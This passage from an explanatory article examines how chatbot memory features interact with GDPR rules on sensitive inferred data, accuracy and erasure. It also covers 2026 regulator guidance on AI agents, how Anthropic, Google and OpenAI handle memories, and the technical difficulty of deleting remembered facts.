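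Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) notes that the exceptions most likely to apply to businesses are consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The CJEU applies the second exception only when the person has explicitly chosen to let an unlimited number of people see the information. Typing a diagnosis into a private chat would not qualify, so a company will usually need explicit consent.

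### Where lawyers disagree

Lawyers differ over how weak a clue can be and still count as sensitive data. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* treats the 2022 ruling as a significant expansion that covers any information that may reveal a protected trait. A commentary on LexBlog finds it unclear where to draw the line, and gives the example of a donation that hints at the donor's politics or religion. Truth on the Market criticizes the Meta ruling for offering little guidance. The judges accepted that visiting some websites can reveal a sensitive trait, but left the national court to decide when it does.

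Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users are Korean and they are ten times as likely as other users to ask for a kimchi recipe. By Bayes' rule, someone who asks for one has about a 9% chance of being Korean, up from 1%, but anyone who concluded that the person was Korean would still be wrong about 91% of the time. None of these rulings sets a minimum probability for an inference to count as special-category data. If 9% is enough, almost any long chat history contains such data, and a company would need explicit consent to remember a recipe request.

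It might also matter whether a person belongs to a group or is just interested in it. Researchers have struggled to tell membership from interest inside models, as with the film recommendations that followed a mention of Kwanzaa. According to JD Supra's *CJEU Advocate General Issues Opinion*, Athanasios Rantos, the Advocate General who advised the Court in the Meta case, doubted that the distinction was relevant or always possible to make.

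A note in which the chatbot has written down the user's ethnicity is a clearer case, because nobody has to deduce anything from it. The hardest case is a guess that never becomes text, such as a pattern of activations that only a probe can detect. The 2022 ruling dealt with deductions people could make from a published name, and it is uncertain how its reasoning applies to activations that exist only briefly while a model writes an answer.

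In 2025 the European Commission considered narrowing the rule. Under a leaked draft, data would have counted as special-category only if they revealed a sensitive trait directly (Addleshaw Goddard, 2025). The Commission's final proposal left the definition unchanged (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, chair of the board of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The wider reform is still under way. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

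### Accuracy, correction and erasure

Ordinary notes have legal protection too. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and up to date, and gives people a right to have errors corrected. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) applies this to a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system might conclude that the user is no longer allergic and let that mistake influence later recommendations, which the two lawyers describe as an accuracy problem in legal terms. The knitting hobby that a model invents for an older woman would also be an accuracy problem, even though Article 9 probably does not apply.

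They add that California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a right to correct their data and expressly treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. A Californian could therefore challenge a chatbot's inference that they like knitting, as well as a misspelled name.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. This right is easier to apply to stored memory than to a model's parameters. Loomba and Leong point out that saved notes are usually kept in storage that the company can search, like a customer database, whereas nobody can look up one user's diagnosis among billions of parameters. The distinction matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI may use personal accounts'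 chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off.

### Regulators' advice in 2026

European regulators have begun to address memory, mostly in advice about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a guide published in February by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), suggests starting a legal analysis by imagining that a human assistant or an outside travel agency did the same job with the same data. A human assistant who had heard about a user's diagnosis in confidence would know not to put it in a letter to an employer.

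The AEPD also warns that an agent's requests to outside services can disclose personal data without the user noticing. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to refine a web search for restaurants. If the user prefers halal food, the search could reveal their religion to another company. Baker McKenzie names halal and kosher products among the goods whose sale may involve sensitive data.

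The law firm Pearl Cohen lists the guide's measures for memory as compartmentalization, sanitization and strict retention periods. For a chatbot, this could mean keeping health conversations separate from work conversations, removing unneeded personal details before saving, and deleting notes after a fixed time. According to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, the body that supervises the EU's own institutions warns that memory lasting beyond a single task makes a system more likely to keep and use personal data unexpectedly.

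Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists the unintended use or inference of special-category data among the new risks of AI agents. Its January report sets out early views and is not formal guidance. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the ICO says companies must tell people when a system may use or infer sensitive data about them, and it considers consent doubtful unless people have a genuine choice, such as using the system without that data. Where a company has no valid legal basis, the ICO recommends considering technical limits on the system's ability to make the inference. Current methods may not be precise enough for this, since Yan and colleagues could rarely remove one demographic cue's influence without disturbing another's.

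The ICO is also preparing a code of practice on AI, and one of its officials has expressed interest in how chatbots gather and use people's data over time, MLex reports.

Storing a chatbot's memory on the user's own phone or computer would reduce the data that companies hold, but it could be subject to the EU law that restricts *cookies*, the small files that websites save on a visitor's device. *Memory as cookies?* considers whether that law applies. If it does, the more private design could be more burdensome for companies, which might then prefer to keep the data on their own servers.

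### What the companies store

Anthropic has the strictest default of the three large providers. Claude leaves sensitive topics out of its memory unless the user switches them on, which looks much like the genuine choice the ICO wants. Google may use such information whenever Gemini's Memory is on. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. It advises people to use an unpersonalized temporary chat when they don't want a conversation to use or create memories, but not everyone will think of this in time. In Dash and colleagues' study of an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory, about 7% of the notes contained specially protected data.

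OpenAI is more careful with ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals and clinics, where the improved memory is off by default. If an administrator switches it on, staff should not enter patients' health information while using it, because OpenAI's contract on handling such data does not cover the feature.

A list of excluded topics is unlikely to catch everything that Article 9 covers. "Planning a trip to Lisbon with husband Tom" is a note about travel, but it also reveals the user's sexual orientation if the user is a man, just as the partners' names did in Lithuania. "Wife Anna" reveals a man's orientation too. If a filter removed only men's husbands, the chatbot would remember straight men's wives and forget gay men's husbands. To treat both groups alike, it would have to forget every user's partner or ask every user for permission.

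The peanut allergy poses the opposite problem, because a strict ban on saving health information would remove it along with the bipolar disorder, and forgetting it could put the user in hospital. Here too the chatbot could ask, "Shall I remember your allergy when I suggest food?" This question gives the user a clear choice about one fact and includes the purpose, so the chatbot would know not to mention the allergy in a cover letter.

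### What survives deletion

Users of all three products can view a list or summary of memories and correct it, although Google offers Gemini's summary only to some of them. Deleting something completely can take more work, because the same fact may be in several places. OpenAI describes what happens in ChatGPT:

| What the user does | What it removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat | A separate saved memory based on it |
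| Deletes a saved memory | The memory, for future personalization | Mentions in old chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Information remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Chooses "Delete and turn off memory" | The information shown in the summary | The past chats |

If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. To remove the diagnosis for good, the user would have to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Even with memory off, OpenAI may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

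Some accounts also offer a version history for saved memories. It helps a user undo a bad update, but only by keeping the old text, which may be what the user wanted to remove.

A running summary makes deletion harder still. In Jiang and colleagues' design, each memory $M_i$ builds on the one before. Suppose a history has ten chunks and the diagnosis is in one chat in the third. Deleting that chat leaves $M_3$ unchanged, and every later memory may have inherited something from it. To remove its influence reliably, the system has to go back to $M_2$ and rewrite the memory from the edited third chunk onwards, which takes eight updates. For chunk $k$ out of $T$, the number is

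$$T-k+1$$

This works only if the system has kept $M_2$. Otherwise it must start from the beginning and make all ten updates. Asking the model to cut the diagnosis from the latest summary takes much less computation, but it could leave a phrase such as "prefers jobs with regular hours because of sleep", which still points to a health problem.

Separate notes with provenance links are easier to clean up. The system can find each note that cites the deleted chat and remove it, or check whether other evidence supports it. But a provenance record that quotes the user holds another copy of the sensitive remark, so the deletion has to cover it too.

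### "Do not remember this"

A user might instead tell the chatbot to forget the diagnosis but keep the rest of the conversation. If the software deletes only the note, the next background review of old chats could find the remark and save it again. To prevent this, the system has to keep some record of what it should forget.

The simplest way to record a user's request to forget something is an instruction such as "Never mention the user's bipolar disorder", but this puts the diagnosis into the context window of every chat that loads the instruction. Reglos, the memory system with the highest published score on PersonaMem-v2, also has to keep some record of the forgotten fact, because it compares possible answers with what the user wanted forgotten.

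Companies that send advertising have a similar problem, because they must keep a record of the address of anyone who has asked them to stop. The record can be a hash, a scrambled code computed from the address, which they compare with the code for each new address. This works because an address hardly varies, whereas a diagnosis can appear as "bipolar", "my lithium" or "the thing I told you about in March", and each phrase would produce a different code.

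Instead of storing the words, a chatbot could mark the messages that contain them so that later reviews skip those messages. The marker only needs to record where the remark is. This prevents the chatbot from relearning the fact from that chat, but if the user mentions lithium in another conversation next month, the marker won't prevent the chatbot from saving it. A broader rule against saving anything about health would cover the new remark and reveal much less about the user, but it would also prevent the chatbot from remembering a peanut allergy.

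A request to forget something can also mean different things. Someone who says "forget that" after a painful conversation may want the chatbot never to raise the subject, while someone about to share their account with a partner wants the text deleted. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" suits the first person but would not protect the second, because the partner could still read the original chat.
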